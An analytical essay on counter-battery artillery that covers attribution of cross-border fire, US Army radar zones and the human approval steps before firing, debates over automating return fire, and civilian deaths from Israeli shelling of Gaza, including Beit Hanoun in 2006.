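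It was unclear who had fired into Turkey from Syria. GBH's *Turkey fires on northern Syria in response to rocket attack* (2012) reports that Syrian government troops had tended to keep away from the border since June, when Syria shot down a Turkish warplane, and that this let rebels operate more freely there. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Origin of Syrian shells into Turkey unclear, US general says*, Lieutenant General Mark Hertling, the U.S. Army's commander in Europe, said the shells might have come from the Syrian army, from rebels who wanted to draw Turkey into the war, or from the PKK, a Kurdish armed group fighting the Turkish state. A week after the attack, *Tension between Turkey and Syria escalates* (2012), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, still called it unclear who was firing and whether they meant to hit Turkey. The Syrian government blamed terrorists.

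The most likely explanation is a stray Syrian army shell. Rebels had taken Tal Abyad, the Syrian town directly across the border from Akçakale, and the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the Syrian army had been shelling the town to hit them. A mortar bomb that flew too far would have landed in Turkey. A Turkish deputy prime minister also said that Syria had apologised for the shelling as an accident, according to a news report in the ICRC's casebook. That apology is hard to reconcile with blaming terrorists, and it is known only through the Turkish side. Still, the apology and the fighting in Tal Abyad together make an accident more plausible than an attack by either of the other suspects.

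If so, Turkey blamed the right army but was probably wrong to call the attack a provocation. Shells continued to land in Turkey after it returned fire, and by 8 October the exchange had entered its sixth day.

The mortar attack came in the afternoon, and the press heard of Turkey's reply only late in the evening. If hours did pass between the attack and the reply, whoever fired the mortar had plenty of time to leave. Turkey could still have hit Syrian army positions near the launch point, but that would have been a strike on the army it blamed rather than counter-fire at the weapon.

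The group that controls an area may not be the one that fired from it. Hezbollah has long been the strongest armed group in southern Lebanon, but other groups have also launched rockets at Israel from there. In April 2023 the Israeli army counted 34 rockets from southern Lebanon in one day and blamed the Palestinian group Hamas. Israel then struck sites it linked to Hamas in both Lebanon and Gaza, choosing its targets by who it thought was responsible. Many analysts doubted that anyone could have fired so many rockets from southern Lebanon without Hezbollah's consent, so even correctly identifying who fired would have left open who had allowed it.

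People can also get the attribution wrong, or at least fail to convince others that they have it right. In August 2013 the Abdullah Azzam Brigades, a group linked to al-Qaeda, claimed responsibility for four rockets fired from southern Lebanon. Israel took time to choose a target, then bombed a base south of Beirut belonging to a Palestinian faction, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine – General Command, which denied any part in the attack. An automatic system that attributed every launch from the south to Hezbollah would have responded faster, but if the Brigades' claim was true, it would also have blamed the wrong group.

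### Who gave the order, and whether anyone meant to fire

Knowing which army fired may not reveal who decided to attack. On 1 December 2012 a Syrian tank fired 13 shells into the Turkish border town of Reyhanli. The shells landed on or near a school, a park and a mosque, but hurt nobody. This time Turkey did not threaten to retaliate, and its officials said nothing in public.

GBH's *A Syrian tank shells Turkey, yet the response is silence. Why?* (2012) gives an explanation for the shelling from Turkish sources and Syrian rebels. The tank belonged to a Syrian colonel whom rebels had surrounded in the town of Harim, less than five miles from the border. He had received no supplies for weeks and had one of his seven tanks left. Rebels listening to his radio said he threatened to shell Turkey and "make an international problem" if his government did not send help. He fired after no help came.

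This account comes partly from the colonel's enemies, who had every reason to portray the Syrian army as desperate and falling apart. If it is accurate, the stranded colonel wanted return fire because he was trying to provoke a border clash. An automatic counter-attack could have located the tank correctly, hit the army that had fired, and still given him what he wanted. The information that might have persuaded Turkey to hold back came from an intercepted conversation, and shell-tracking sensors could not have provided it.

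Sometimes nobody intends the shot. At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four 14.5 mm rounds at a guard post on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone, which separates the two Koreas. South Korean guards fired back 32 minutes later, in two volleys, and broadcast two warnings. United Nations Command (2020), the American-led body that supervises the armistice from the southern side, investigated and concluded that both sides had violated it.

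The investigators knew far more than a radar crew would. They knew which side's guard post had fired the rounds, what calibre they were and when they were fired. They also had the full cooperation of the South Korean army and more than three weeks to investigate. North Korea never formally answered their request for information, and they still could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired on purpose or by mistake (UPI, 2020). South Korean officials, and later the U.S. secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had said they thought the shots were accidental.

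This was an exchange of gunfire between fixed posts, so it differs from counter-fire at a hidden mortar. It is still useful because the location and the party, which were the hardest things to establish on the Syrian border, were not in dispute. Only intent was in question, and three weeks of investigation did not establish it, so an officer would have no hope of doing so in one minute.

It would make no sense to forbid return fire until someone has proved that the attack was deliberate, because rounds fired by mistake also kill people. In the middle of a war, the motive behind a single mortar bomb usually matters little to the soldiers under it. It can matter a great deal when two sides are observing a truce, because the reply may be the first deliberate shot. An officer who cannot find out what the other side intended can still consider what a deliberate reply would lead to if the first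 shot was a mistake.

Delay alone does not guarantee a sound response. The South Korean guards took 32 minutes to return fire, far longer than any counter-fire mission allows, and the United Nations Command still found that their reply broke the armistice.

### What a sensor can and cannot establish

The table shows which facts about an attack each kind of evidence can support. The second column covers sensors that detect the shot, and the third covers a camera with a clear view of the launch point.

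| Question | Radar or microphones | Camera | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the weapon when it fired? | Yes, to within the location error | Only if it was watching at that moment | A second sensor in another place |
| Is the weapon still there? | Only if it fires again | Yes, unless something hides it | Soldiers or observers nearby |
| Is the crew still there? | No; a timer or radio link may have fired the weapon | It can show people, but often not what part they played | Video that runs without a break from the moment of firing |
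| Did the people there know about the attack? | No | Rarely | Intercepted messages, or questioning afterwards |
| Which party fired? | No | Sometimes, from vehicles or uniforms | Knowledge of who holds the area and who else operates in it |
| Who ordered the fire, and was it deliberate? | No | No | Intercepted messages or contact with the other side, and sometimes nothing |

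## How a detection becomes a fire order, and where a person can stop it

A weapon-locating radar can trigger a strike request before anyone has checked what is at the launch point. In the U.S. Army's system, some detections do this automatically, and the request goes out unless an operator stops it. Several people then handle the request before a gun fires, and each can refuse it, but most see little more than a coordinate on a map.

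When the mortar in the yard fires its first round at the base, the radar handles the detection according to areas that officers have already marked in its computer.

### Radar zones

These areas are called radar zones, and they set the priority of each detection. The U.S. Army's 2015 manual describes four kinds.

| Zone | Where officers draw it | What a detection produces |
|---|---|---|
| Critical friendly zone | Around troops or a site whose loss would seriously endanger the mission | A first-priority call for fire on the launch point, if the computer predicts that the round will land in the zone |
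| Call-for-fire zone | Around a known or suspected enemy firing position | A second-priority call for fire, which the commander can raise to first |
| Artillery target intelligence zone | Around enemy ground that the commander wants to watch | A report, with no call for fire |
| Censor zone | Usually around friendly guns, so that the radar does not report them as enemy | Nothing |

If the base is a critical friendly zone, the mortar's first round produces a first-priority call for fire on the yard. Under both the older manual, *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, and the 2015 manual, the call is immediate unless the radar operator overrides it by hand.

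The two zones that produce calls for fire differ in what officers know about the target. Officers draw a call-for-fire zone around ground they expect to attack, so they have at least had a chance to study it. They draw a critical friendly zone around ground they want to defend, and the enemy can fire on it from anywhere within range. Rounds headed for a critical friendly zone get the highest priority because they are the most dangerous to the base. This makes sense for protecting the base, but the most urgent requests may then be for strikes on places nobody has studied, where officers have the least information about who lives there.

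The first-priority call also depends on the predicted point of impact. Because that prediction is typically about 250 metres off, a round headed for a field 200 metres outside the base could trigger the call, while one headed for a building just inside the fence might not.

The zones are poorly suited to protecting a town. If officers put an intelligence zone around the town, the radar would only report most launches from it. Rounds aimed at the base would still trigger an automatic call for fire, because *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems* applies that call to any weapon firing into a critical friendly zone. A censor zone would stop even those calls, but the radar ignores everything from inside it, so the base would get no report of the mortar at all. The U.S. Army also cautions that a censor zone is a window in the radar's view above the ground and does not match the map grid below. The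 zone could therefore hide a weapon outside the town.

People make decisions about the zones long before the mortar fires. Targeting officers develop them, the brigade commander approves and ranks those that the fire support officer nominates, and the staff plans the events that will switch each one on or off. The U.S. Army treats counter-fire in "stability tasks", such as policing an area or supporting a local government, as essentially the same as in attack or defence, though it adds that an accurate location becomes extremely important.

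### From the request to the gun

A call for fire is a request that someone still has to act on. Artillery normally works as a team made up of an observer, a fire direction centre and a firing unit, according to *FM 6-30*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual on observed fire. The observer finds a target and asks for fire. The fire direction centre works out how to aim the guns and sends the firing unit its commands. In the automatic call, the radar replaces the observer, the only member of the team who would have seen the target.

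The call reaches either the fires cell, the staff that coordinates artillery with other weapons, or the counterfire operations section, which in an American brigade is six people under a targeting officer. Their main tool is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes it as fire control and battle management software that all the U.S. services use to track friendly units and direct available guns and aircraft. Four tasks remain before a gun can fire.

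1. The section checks the target. It applies the unit's target selection standards, which are criteria for deciding whether a report is good enough to count as a target or only as a suspected one. It also brings in reports from troops who have been shelled, which can confirm that somebody really did fire.
2. Someone carries out the clearance of fire.
3. The section chooses a weapon from the attack guidance matrix, a table approved in advance that matches types of target to ways of attacking them. The choice can be a howitzer, a mortar, an aircraft or electronic jamming.
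4. The fire direction centre calculates the bearing, elevation and propellant charge and sends them to the gun, and the crew loads and fires.

Units can adapt this drill to their own procedures. If the radar mislabels a rocket as a mortar, the error takes effect at the third step, where the matrix sets the return fire according to that label.

### Clearance of fire

Clearance is the step at which someone is supposed to check who else might be at the launch point. White's *Clearance of Fires* reports that in the 1990s, instructors at the National Training Center, the US Army's large desert exercise ground in California, saw that most heavy brigades had no procedure that ensured positive clearance. Army doctrine did not give them a standard one. In the most common method, an officer looked at the situation map and declared the coordinate clear if it had no sticker for a friendly unit.

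Checking a target against stickers on a map can fail even for friendly troops, if a patrol has moved and nobody has moved its sticker. It can't protect civilians, because the stickers mark only troops. Digital maps have since made it much easier to keep friendly positions up to date, but they don't show where civilians are unless someone adds homes, schools and hospitals and then finds out whether people are in them. An officer can honestly report that a target is clear after checking only for friendly forces.

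Staff also need to clear the air above the target, because a shell on its way to the yard may cross the path of a helicopter or drone. Andrew Shaughnessy, an artillery captain writing in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2022), calls clearing airspace and keeping different units' fires separate frequent "major chokepoints" in counter-fire. He proposes software that would predict where the enemy will fire from next, so that staff could start clearing the ground and air before the radar detects anything.

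Early clearance works better for aircraft than for civilians. A headquarters can order its own helicopters to stay out of a corridor for the next hour, but it can't stop a family from returning to the yard after the check. A yard that was empty at noon may have people in it when the mortar fires at 12:30.

### Quickfire channels, and who controls the radar

A detection usually passes through the counterfire section or the fires cell before it reaches the battery. A quickfire channel, which is a direct data or voice link from radar to battery, can bypass them. The battery then gets the target sooner, but it may never get the section's other information, such as a second radar's track or a shelling report.

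The U.S. Army requires "positive" clearance controls on such a channel, but its paragraph on them does not specify what form they should take. The battery might have to wait until headquarters confirms that the target is clear, or headquarters might listen to the channel and speak up only if it objects. The second arrangement would let the battery fire even when the radio has failed or the officer listening is busy, so it is hard to see how it could count as positive control.

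Who can refuse a strike also depends on who controls the radar. Under centralised control, a brigade keeps its radars under its own command and sends detections to the fires cell or the counterfire section. The U.S. Army says this provides for positive clearance of ground and air before a mission. Under decentralised control, the brigade assigns a radar to support one firing unit directly. The counterfire section can monitor the radar's reports but doesn't control the radar. This leaves fewer steps between detection and firing, and the Army again warns that units must have clearance procedures in place.

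The U.S. Army expects radar control to be more decentralised in an attack, when troops and radars keep moving and a unit that has just come under fire may need counterfire quickly. It also prefers the decentralised method for a division without a supporting artillery brigade, since the division would otherwise have to take guns from its own brigades.

Central control can still be fast. The dedicated counter-fire headquarters that Gonzalez favours is meant to shorten the time from detection to firing, because it would control the radars and have a battery reserved for the task. He says this depends on a "permissive environment", in which commanders have already drawn boundaries and arranged the airspace so that most strikes need little further coordination. The arrangement puts one identifiable officer in charge of each strike, with reports from several radars to compare. It saves time by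 settling questions about friendly troops and aircraft beforehand, but this does not establish whether civilians are in the homes next to the mortar.

In October 2021 the Army replaced the 2015 manual with a new edition, *Field Artillery Counterfire and Weapons Locating Radar Operations*. The articles by Gonzalez and in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin draw on the new edition and suggest that the basic method has not changed. Gonzalez still divides counter-fire into proactive and reactive, and Shaughnessy still expects officers to draw call-for-fire zones. Neither describes a change to the operator's override or to the controls on quickfire channels. The default settings described here are therefore firmly established only for the 2015 edition and the older manual.

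### Where someone can refuse

The table follows a round that the computer predicts will land in a critical friendly zone, on the usual route through the counterfire section.

| Who can refuse | What they see | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Radar operator | Launch point, predicted point of impact, speed and radar reflection of the projectile | The call for fire goes out |
| Counterfire section or fires cell | The call for fire, a map of recent detections, perhaps shelling reports or a second radar's track | The request waits |
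| Officer who clears the fire | Friendly positions, aircraft routes, and any protected places that someone has marked | The request waits, if the unit requires positive clearance |
| Fire direction centre | Coordinate, type of target and the firing data | No command reaches the gun |
| Gun crew | Bearing, elevation, charge and type of shell | The gun does not fire |

The manuals explicitly state the default only for the radar operator. The other entries follow from how the work is done, since each of those steps requires a person to send a message or load a shell. A quickfire channel can remove the step in the second row, and the third row depends on which kind of control the unit has set up.

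The radar operator is the only person in the chain whose inaction lets the process continue, and is badly placed to judge a strike. The U.S. Army's list of the operator's duties includes running the equipment, correcting the height of launch points from a contour map, transmitting them and keeping a record, but not finding out what is at the launch point. An operator might reasonably override a call because the track looks like an aircraft, but would have no way of knowing about a house next to the mortar.

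The counterfire section knows more, though perhaps less than one would expect. In 2022, according to the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, counterfire officers recorded incoming fire on whiteboards or in spreadsheets, and AFATDS could show them only the locations of recent detections on a standard military map. Such a map can show that the yard is in a town. To learn whether anyone is there, the officer has to ask for a drone or call someone who can see the yard.

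The gun crew could refuse to fire, but they have no basis for refusing, because a bearing and an elevation don't show whether the shell will land on a forest or a school. On many guns, people have to load the shells by hand, and a standard 155 mm shell weighs about 100 pounds. Fully automatic counter-fire is physically impossible with those guns. A howitzer with an automatic loader, or a rocket launcher with loaded tubes, doesn't need anyone to load it before it fires, so the software determines whether it waits for a person by default.

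So a chain of five people may not include a commander's review. If the section passes on every first-priority call, the clearing officer checks only for friendly units, and the crew carries out the orders it receives, nobody has decided whether this yard should be attacked.

### When calls arrive faster than anyone can check them

The default matters mainly when calls for fire come in faster than people can deal with them. An attentive officer with only one call will answer it whatever the default is.

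Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy barrage produces 12 calls for fire a minute for five minutes, and that one officer can properly check three a minute. By the end there have been 60 calls, and the officer has checked 15. Under "hold until approved", the other 45 are waiting. Under "fire unless stopped", with only a short delay before each shot, the other 45 have gone ahead without a check. The share that escapes review is:

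unreviewed share = 1 − (checks per minute ÷ calls per minute)

Here the unreviewed share is 1 − 3/12, or 75%. If one in ten of the launch points is wrong or has civilians beside it, four or five of the unreviewed strikes hit such places. Checking every call would take four officers working at the same speed.

Holding the calls also puts soldiers at risk, because some of the 45 weapons are still firing at the base while their calls wait. They may kill soldiers who would have lived if the guns had fired back at once. Other weapons have left their launch points by the time the officer reaches their calls. An officer who works through the list from the oldest call may spend the whole barrage reviewing calls for weapons that have already moved. Taking the newest call of the highest priority first would help, as would software that drops a call once it is too old to be useful.

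The radar is also less trustworthy during a barrage, because the Q-53 did worse in testing when several weapons fired together. Under "fire unless stopped", people do less checking when the radar is more likely to be wrong.

*Tactical Employment of Field Artillery Target Acquisition Assets*, an older American manual, also warns that rapid enemy fire can fill the radar's display queue, so that the crew misses new firing locations unless the operator clears the backlog. Missing a location endangers no one at the launch point, but an operator who is busy clearing the queue has little attention left for deciding which automatic calls to override. The override therefore offers the least protection during heavy fire, when the radar is sending the most calls.

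A unit can choose different defaults for different steps. It could let the radar send its calls automatically, which saves time and harms nobody, and still require a person's approval before the gun fires. The U.S. manuals describe broadly this arrangement for the usual route. The danger is that the shot, like the message, will go ahead unless someone stops it. This can happen without any new weapon if a battery on a quickfire channel starts to treat silence from headquarters as permission to fire.

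### Software that connects the sensor to the weapon

Newer projects are meant to automate steps that people now carry out between detection and firing. One is the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), a U.S. Army plan for the guns on ground combat vehicles. Army Technology, a trade news site, reported on it in about 2019, when the Army was looking for companies to build it. The Army wanted vehicles that could acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. That figure was a goal in a notice to industry and was not based on test results.

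ATLAS would help a crew shoot at something its sensors can see. It is not a counter-fire system, but a vehicle would need the same first steps, finding a target and aiming the gun, to return fire. Some designs connect a gunshot detector to a motorised mount that turns the gun towards the sound. If the mount only turns the gun, the gunner gains a few seconds and can look through the sight before deciding whether to fire. With the same microphones, motors and gun, the system could also fire without the gunner if its software allowed it, and the sound alone would then determine the target.

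The Pentagon's assurance about ATLAS left that difference unclear. According to Army Technology, the department said that Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a human decision on every use of lethal force, "meaning that human operators can veto actions proposed by the machine". But a veto guarantees a human decision on each shot only if the machine waits for an answer before it fires.

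Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to the word "veto" for this reason. He told the site that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", and that a person whose only role is to veto a target chosen by the machine lacks meaningful control. In his view, someone has to deliberate on whether each target is legitimate before every attack. This is stricter than switching from "fire unless stopped" to "hold until approved", because an officer can approve a strike without deliberating on it.

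Shaughnessy's proposal in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin is specifically about counter-fire, and in one version it goes further than ATLAS. If machine learning could predict an enemy battery's next firing position, guns could aim there in advance, unloaded, and fire as soon as the radar detected a launch from it. Alternatively, the prediction could "trigger unobserved Fires after a certain time", which means shelling a position that nobody was watching and from which no one had yet fired. He does not say that either process would exclude a person, and in 2022 the software was one officer's idea. He suggested training it at first on data from the Army's own exercises, which he acknowledged would reflect American tactics and equipment, so it might predict a real enemy badly.

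AFATDS has been in service for many years, and the manuals describe radars that automatically send it calls for fire, so armed forces have automated the request. But neither the U.S. Army's 2015 manual nor the account of ATLAS in Army Technology describes a fielded system that attacks launch points without a human decision.

Both documents are too old to rule out such a system in 2025 or 2026, and they cover only one country. Proof that one exists would have to show that an army had put it into service and that its guns had fired at a calculated launch point without a person's command. A manufacturer's claim to have linked "sensor to shooter" in seconds would not be enough, because the U.S. Army's radars already have such a link and people still fire the guns. Film of a gun turning and firing would not be enough either, because it would not show whether someone in a command post pressed a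 button or the software fired the gun after a few seconds without an answer.

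## What return fire does when the launch point is among civilians

Once a battery fires at the mortar in the yard, the danger to the neighbours depends on three distances. The first is the location error, which is the gap between the point the radar calculated and where the mortar stood. The second is how far the shells scatter around the calculated point, and the third is how far from its burst each shell can kill or wound people. Guided shells scatter much less, but they will hit the wrong house if the coordinate is wrong, and even a direct hit on the mortar can kill people in the street outside.

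### How far one shell reaches

The Israeli guns that shelled Gaza in 2005 and 2006 mostly fired the M107, a 155 mm high-explosive shell that weighs about 44 kilograms and bursts into some 2,000 fragments. Human Rights Watch puts its expected lethal radius, within which people are likely to die, at 50 to 150 metres, and its casualty radius, within which people are likely to be injured, at 100 to 300 metres. Both ranges come from press reports, because the organisation knew of no figures from the Israeli army. The area within the lethal radius could therefore be anywhere from less than one hectare to about seven.

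The harm to civilians depends largely on the fuse and on the cover between them and the burst. An impact fuse sets off the shell when it hits the ground or a roof. A proximity fuse sets it off in the air above the target, so fragments can reach people lying down or crouching behind a low wall.

Two cases from northern Gaza show how much the effect can vary. On 6 April 2006, a shell burst about 30 metres, by a relative's estimate, from two farmers in a greenhouse. It injured both but killed neither. Three weeks earlier, a shell fragment about 10 centimetres across broke the window of an upper-floor flat and landed on a couch. A student had been sitting there until his family phoned to ask him to come downstairs.

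A battery usually fires several shells, and people near where the first one lands have to guess where the next will fall. Sofia Gabin heard two shells fall far from her courtyard in Beit Lahiya on 10 April 2006 and sent her children indoors. The third came through the roof and killed her eight-year-old daughter, Hadi. The ICRC (2025) recorded an account of a family sitting in the front yard when a shell hit the garden next to their building. Within seconds another hit the house and killed ten of them.

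The ICRC says these weapons affect a wide area because of their explosive charge and their inaccuracy. No treaty expressly bans their use in towns, but since 2011 the ICRC has called on armed forces not to use heavy explosive weapons in populated areas unless they take enough measures to reduce the risk to civilians.

### Adding the errors together

The location error and the scatter of the shells usually have separate causes. If they are independent, they combine like this:

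combined CEP = √(location CEP² + shell CEP²)

If the radar's CEP is 50 metres, as before, and half the shells fall within 25 metres of the aim point, the combined CEP is √(2,500 + 625), or about 56 metres. About 11% of the shells would then land more than 100 metres from the mortar, according to the CEP formula given earlier. If the shell CEP is 100 metres instead of 25, the combined CEP is 112 metres, and about 57% of the shells would land more than 100 metres away.

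Suppose one house stands 100 metres from the mortar and another 200 metres away. The same assumptions give the share of shells that would land within 50 metres of each house.

| | Shell CEP of 25 m | Shell CEP of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Combined CEP | 56 m | 112 m |
| Shells over 100 m from the mortar | 11% | 57% |
| Shells within 50 m of the nearer house | 8% | 8% |
| Shells within 50 m of the farther house | Under 0.1% | Under 2% |

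The less accurate gun is no more dangerous to the nearer house. It misses the mortar far more often, but its misses spread over a larger area, which puts the farther house in danger. A more accurate gun therefore does little to protect the people closest to the mortar. The last two rows include only shells that land near a house, but if the lethal radius is 150 metres, a shell that lands exactly on the mortar can kill someone standing outside the nearer house.

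These percentages are averages over many missions, each with its own location error. Within one mission, every shell is aimed at the same coordinate. If the radar is exactly right and the shell CEP is 25 metres, almost no shell lands more than 100 metres from the mortar. If the radar puts the mortar 100 metres too far east, slightly more than half the shells land more than 100 metres from it, all of them to the east. A wrong location shifts the whole salvo, so firing more shells does not correct the error. Consistent guns produce a tight group of craters even when the location is wrong.

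Artillery crews normally correct their aim by firing a marking shell and then adjustment shells until they are on target. A person or a sensor has to detect where those shells land, and in a town the first ones may hit a house.

### Safety distances

Shells scatter around the aim point and can harm people some distance from where they land. To protect civilians, an army can set a safety distance, a minimum gap between the aim point and the nearest populated area. An officer with a map that shows homes can check this gap without knowing the radar's error, because the guns fire at the calculated point even if the mortar was somewhere else. If the mortar is in a yard between houses, even a safety distance of 100 metres rules out return fire with artillery.

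The Israeli newspaper Ha'aretz reported in April 2006 that the army had cut its safety distance in Gaza from 300 metres to 100. The army did not confirm this to Human Rights Watch. It did not deny it in Israel's High Court either, according to Michael Sfard, a lawyer for six human rights groups that challenged the change there. The army's chief lawyer, Brigadier General Avihai Mandelblit, said that armed groups might move closer to homes if they knew the limits. Secrecy is sensible for that reason, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the rule.

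A person 100 metres from the aim point is within casualty range by most of the quoted figures and may be within the lethal radius. Archbishop Desmond Tutu and the law professor Christine Chinkin wrote in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the high-level fact-finding mission to Beit Hanoun* (2008) that the policy of firing so close to civilians was "almost certain to cause casualties at one time or another". An unnamed Israeli officer had admitted to Ha'aretz that the army could not be sure the next attacks would kill no civilians, but he defended the shelling, saying it made rocket crews hurry and aim badly.

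Israeli officials put the usual error of a 155 mm shell at 25 metres. If that is a CEP, the formula predicts that only about one shell in 65,000 would land more than 100 metres from its aim point. The army fired fewer than 15,000 at Gaza in this period, yet Human Rights Watch documented direct hits on several homes. Either the shells scattered much more widely than the officials believed, or crews sometimes aimed at the wrong place or closer to homes than the rule allowed.

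### The shelling of Gaza, 2005 to 2007

The Israeli army fired more than 14,600 artillery shells into Gaza between its withdrawal in September 2005 and May 2007, killing 59 Palestinians and injuring 270. Palestinian groups had fired about 1,700 rockets at Israel by November 2006, and the army shelled launch sites and suspected launch areas to stop the rockets. Some of this shelling came seconds or minutes after a rocket, and some came much later.

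Human Rights Watch counted 12 women, 17 children under 16 and a 60-year-old man among the 38 people killed by shells up to September 2006. It identified five of the other eight men as civilians. The army did not answer when the organisation asked whether any of the dead were fighters.

Most shells landed in open areas, and the great majority of strikes caused no civilian casualties. On average, there was one death for roughly every 250 shells, and Mandelblit cited the low number of injuries as proof that the army's restrictions worked. But the average is a poor guide to any one strike, because 23 of the 59 deaths came from a single attack on Beit Hanoun.

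Open ground was not always empty, either. On 17 April 2006 about 20 boys were playing football roughly 300 metres from a housing complex in Beit Lahiya. Their ball rolled away, two of them ran after it, and a shell landed nearby, killing Mamduh al-'Ubaid, 15, and injuring two other boys. The army replied that it had not fired towards populated areas. That may well have been true, but a safety distance measured from buildings does not protect people outdoors who are away from them.

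Casualties rose sharply after the reported change in April, but so did the amount of fire. The army fired 446 shells in March and 4,522 in April, according to Human Rights Watch's November 2006 news release *Israel: IDF Probe No Substitute for Real Investigation*. Ten times as many shells would cause about ten times as many casualties even if the risk from each shell stayed the same. Comparing deaths per shell before and after the change would separate the two causes, but there were too few deaths beforehand to give a usable rate. Human Rights Watch attributes the rise in casualties to the two causes combined.

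It also claims that every death between December 2005 and May 2007 came after the beginning of April 2006. Human Rights Watch (2008) makes the same claim about all civilian deaths from September 2005 onwards. Yet the chapter that makes the original claim also records that an artillery strike killed Yasir Abu Jarad, a taxi driver, at the edge of Beit Hanoun on 5 January 2006. The two statements cannot both be right, and the UN casualty data behind the claim may have missed his death, which the organisation recorded in its own fieldwork. The 2006 news release says only that "almost all" of that year's civilian casualties had occurred since April. One extra death does not change the pattern, but it means the shelling had already killed someone before the reported cut.

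The army often seems not to have known what its shells had hit. On 4 April about 50 shells landed in a field at the edge of Beit Lahiya over half an hour. Other shells destroyed several homes belonging to one family, and shrapnel killed a man coming to visit them. The army said it was unaware of any injury there. After the shell that killed Hadi Gabin, it said it had fired at open spaces and "no deviation was observed". Either nobody was watching closely where these shells landed, or the army's answers were wrong for some other reason.

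Armed groups regularly launched rockets from open ground behind the Nada Apartments, a large complex in northern Gaza. The army had often shelled that ground without harming residents. In July 2006 the groups began launching rockets about 100 metres from the buildings, and the shelling moved closer too. Human Rights Watch found that the shells had to fly over the apartments to reach the launch area, so any that fell short could land on them.

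Shells hit the complex and its surroundings on three days that month, killing four civilians and wounding 14. On the first day, the shelling came in five bursts over about 11 hours. During that time, the Palestinian security forces told their Israeli counterparts that the shelling was endangering civilians. An army spokesperson later blamed misfired shells, but the army's letters to Human Rights Watch did not mention an error. Whatever the cause, there was time between bursts to act on the warning.

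### Beit Hanoun, 8 November 2006

Beit Hanoun is a town of more than 35,000 people near Gaza's border with Israel. Israeli ground troops had left about 24 hours before the shelling, after a week-long operation, and many residents were sleeping properly for the first time in days.

The army was aiming at open land outside the town. The target was a grove from which a Palestinian group had fired rockets at the Israeli city of Ashkelon the night before, according to press reports cited in the Forward's *Gaza Bomb Leaves Political Aftershocks*. Major General Yoav Galant, who led the army's Southern Command, said his officers expected another launch from there that morning. Greenberg's *IDF: Malfunction possible cause of Gaza incident* quotes him as saying that shelling such an area gives "a good chance that you are preventing an attack".

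The previous night's rockets had landed long before the shelling. Officers had hours to consider the target, and they chose it from intelligence about what might happen next. The shelling was therefore not an automatic counter-attack or even an immediate reply.

At about 5.35 a.m. the first 155 mm shell hit a house on Hamad Street. The UN Human Rights Council's mission found that 12 shells landed on about 1.5 hectares over the next half hour, six of them inside a circle 50 metres across. The first shell drove families out of their homes and into the street, where they gathered to help the injured. Later shells landed among them. The first ambulance to arrive came under fire, and its crew had to abandon it.

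Counts of the dead differ. Human Rights Watch counts 23, made up of 19 people it lists and four who later died of their wounds. Tutu and Chinkin, who visited 18 months afterwards, give 19, including seven children and six women. Their count includes people who had been mortally wounded, so later deaths do not fully explain the gap. The Jerusalem Post and Ynet News' *No investigation into deadly shelling of Beit Hanoun in 2006* both give 21 without explaining the figure. All but one or two of the victims belonged to the Athamna family.

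#### What went wrong with the guns

An army inquiry under Major General Meir Kalifi presented its findings the next day. Amos Harel's Ha'aretz report, *IDF Inquiry: Radar Malfunction Caused Botched Shelling* (2006), attributes the error to a faulty electronic card in the battery's Shilem system. The card, a replacement installed five days earlier, supplied the wrong coordinates. The army had used Shilem for about 30 years, and Kalifi's team found no earlier case of this fault.

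Harel calls Shilem a guidance system, while other accounts describe a radar. The inquiry reportedly recommended that people track where shells fall "in addition to the radar", which suggests this radar followed the army's own shells. If so, the battery may have been using the same device to correct its aim and to check that its shells were landing in the right place, in which case nobody at the guns could have spotted the fault from its readings.

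Harel and Avi Issacharoff reported a different lapse in another Ha'aretz article, which Human Rights Watch quotes. The battery had aimed with the previous night's range data. Procedure required the crew to reset the range and bearing that morning because changes in the weather alter a shell's path. The journalists thought that skipping this step could account for a miss of 450 metres. The old data and the faulty card may both have contributed. According to the Mail & Guardian's *How Israel put Gaza civilians in firing line* (2006), the army reportedly said that the card fault had increased the usual error from 25 metres to 200. An error of 200 metres would not by itself move shells from the grove to Hamad Street.

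Survivors told the UN mission that they could believe in one stray shell but not in 12. The number of shells is weaker evidence against a mistake than it seems, because one wrong coordinate sends every shell to the same wrong place. A battery firing consistently on bad data would produce a pattern like the six craters in a circle 50 metres across.

The mission had better reasons to doubt Israel's reported account, which was that the battery fired 24 shells at two targets, the first 12 landed correctly, and six of the next 12 hit the town. Tutu and Chinkin found no evidence of the earlier shelling, and thought it odd that most residents were asleep or at prayer if heavy shells had just landed 450 metres away. Palestinian police also concluded that six of the shells had come from the east and six from the south-east. If two batteries did hit the same street, a faulty card in one could not explain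 both sets of hits unless the batteries shared its data. The mission could not check any of this against Israeli records because the Israeli government refused to cooperate.

#### A missing observer, and no prosecution

If the army's account is right, neither version of the safety distance would have prevented these deaths. The Jerusalem Post reports that the aim point was more than 450 metres from the edge of the town, beyond the old limit of 300. A commander who checked the target on a map could have approved it in good faith. By the army's account, the error came after that decision, when the guns fired at a different place.

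An observer who could see Hamad Street and speak to the battery might have stopped the shelling after the first or second shell. The shelling lasted around half an hour, and amateur video of the last three shells shows gaps of about a minute and a quarter between them. A Ha'aretz correspondent asked the next day why nobody had watched where the shells landed. A commander's review before firing cannot stop shelling that has already begun, so fire near a town also needs an observer.

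About 15 months later Mandelblit decided against any legal action. He concluded that nobody had meant to hit civilians, that a rare and severe failure in the fire-control system had caused the error, and that the failure was too unusual to connect anyone's conduct to the result. Ynet News reports that he found those involved not negligent. The Jerusalem Post reports a narrower finding, which leaves room for some negligence: they were not "substantially or severely negligent" enough to justify legal action.

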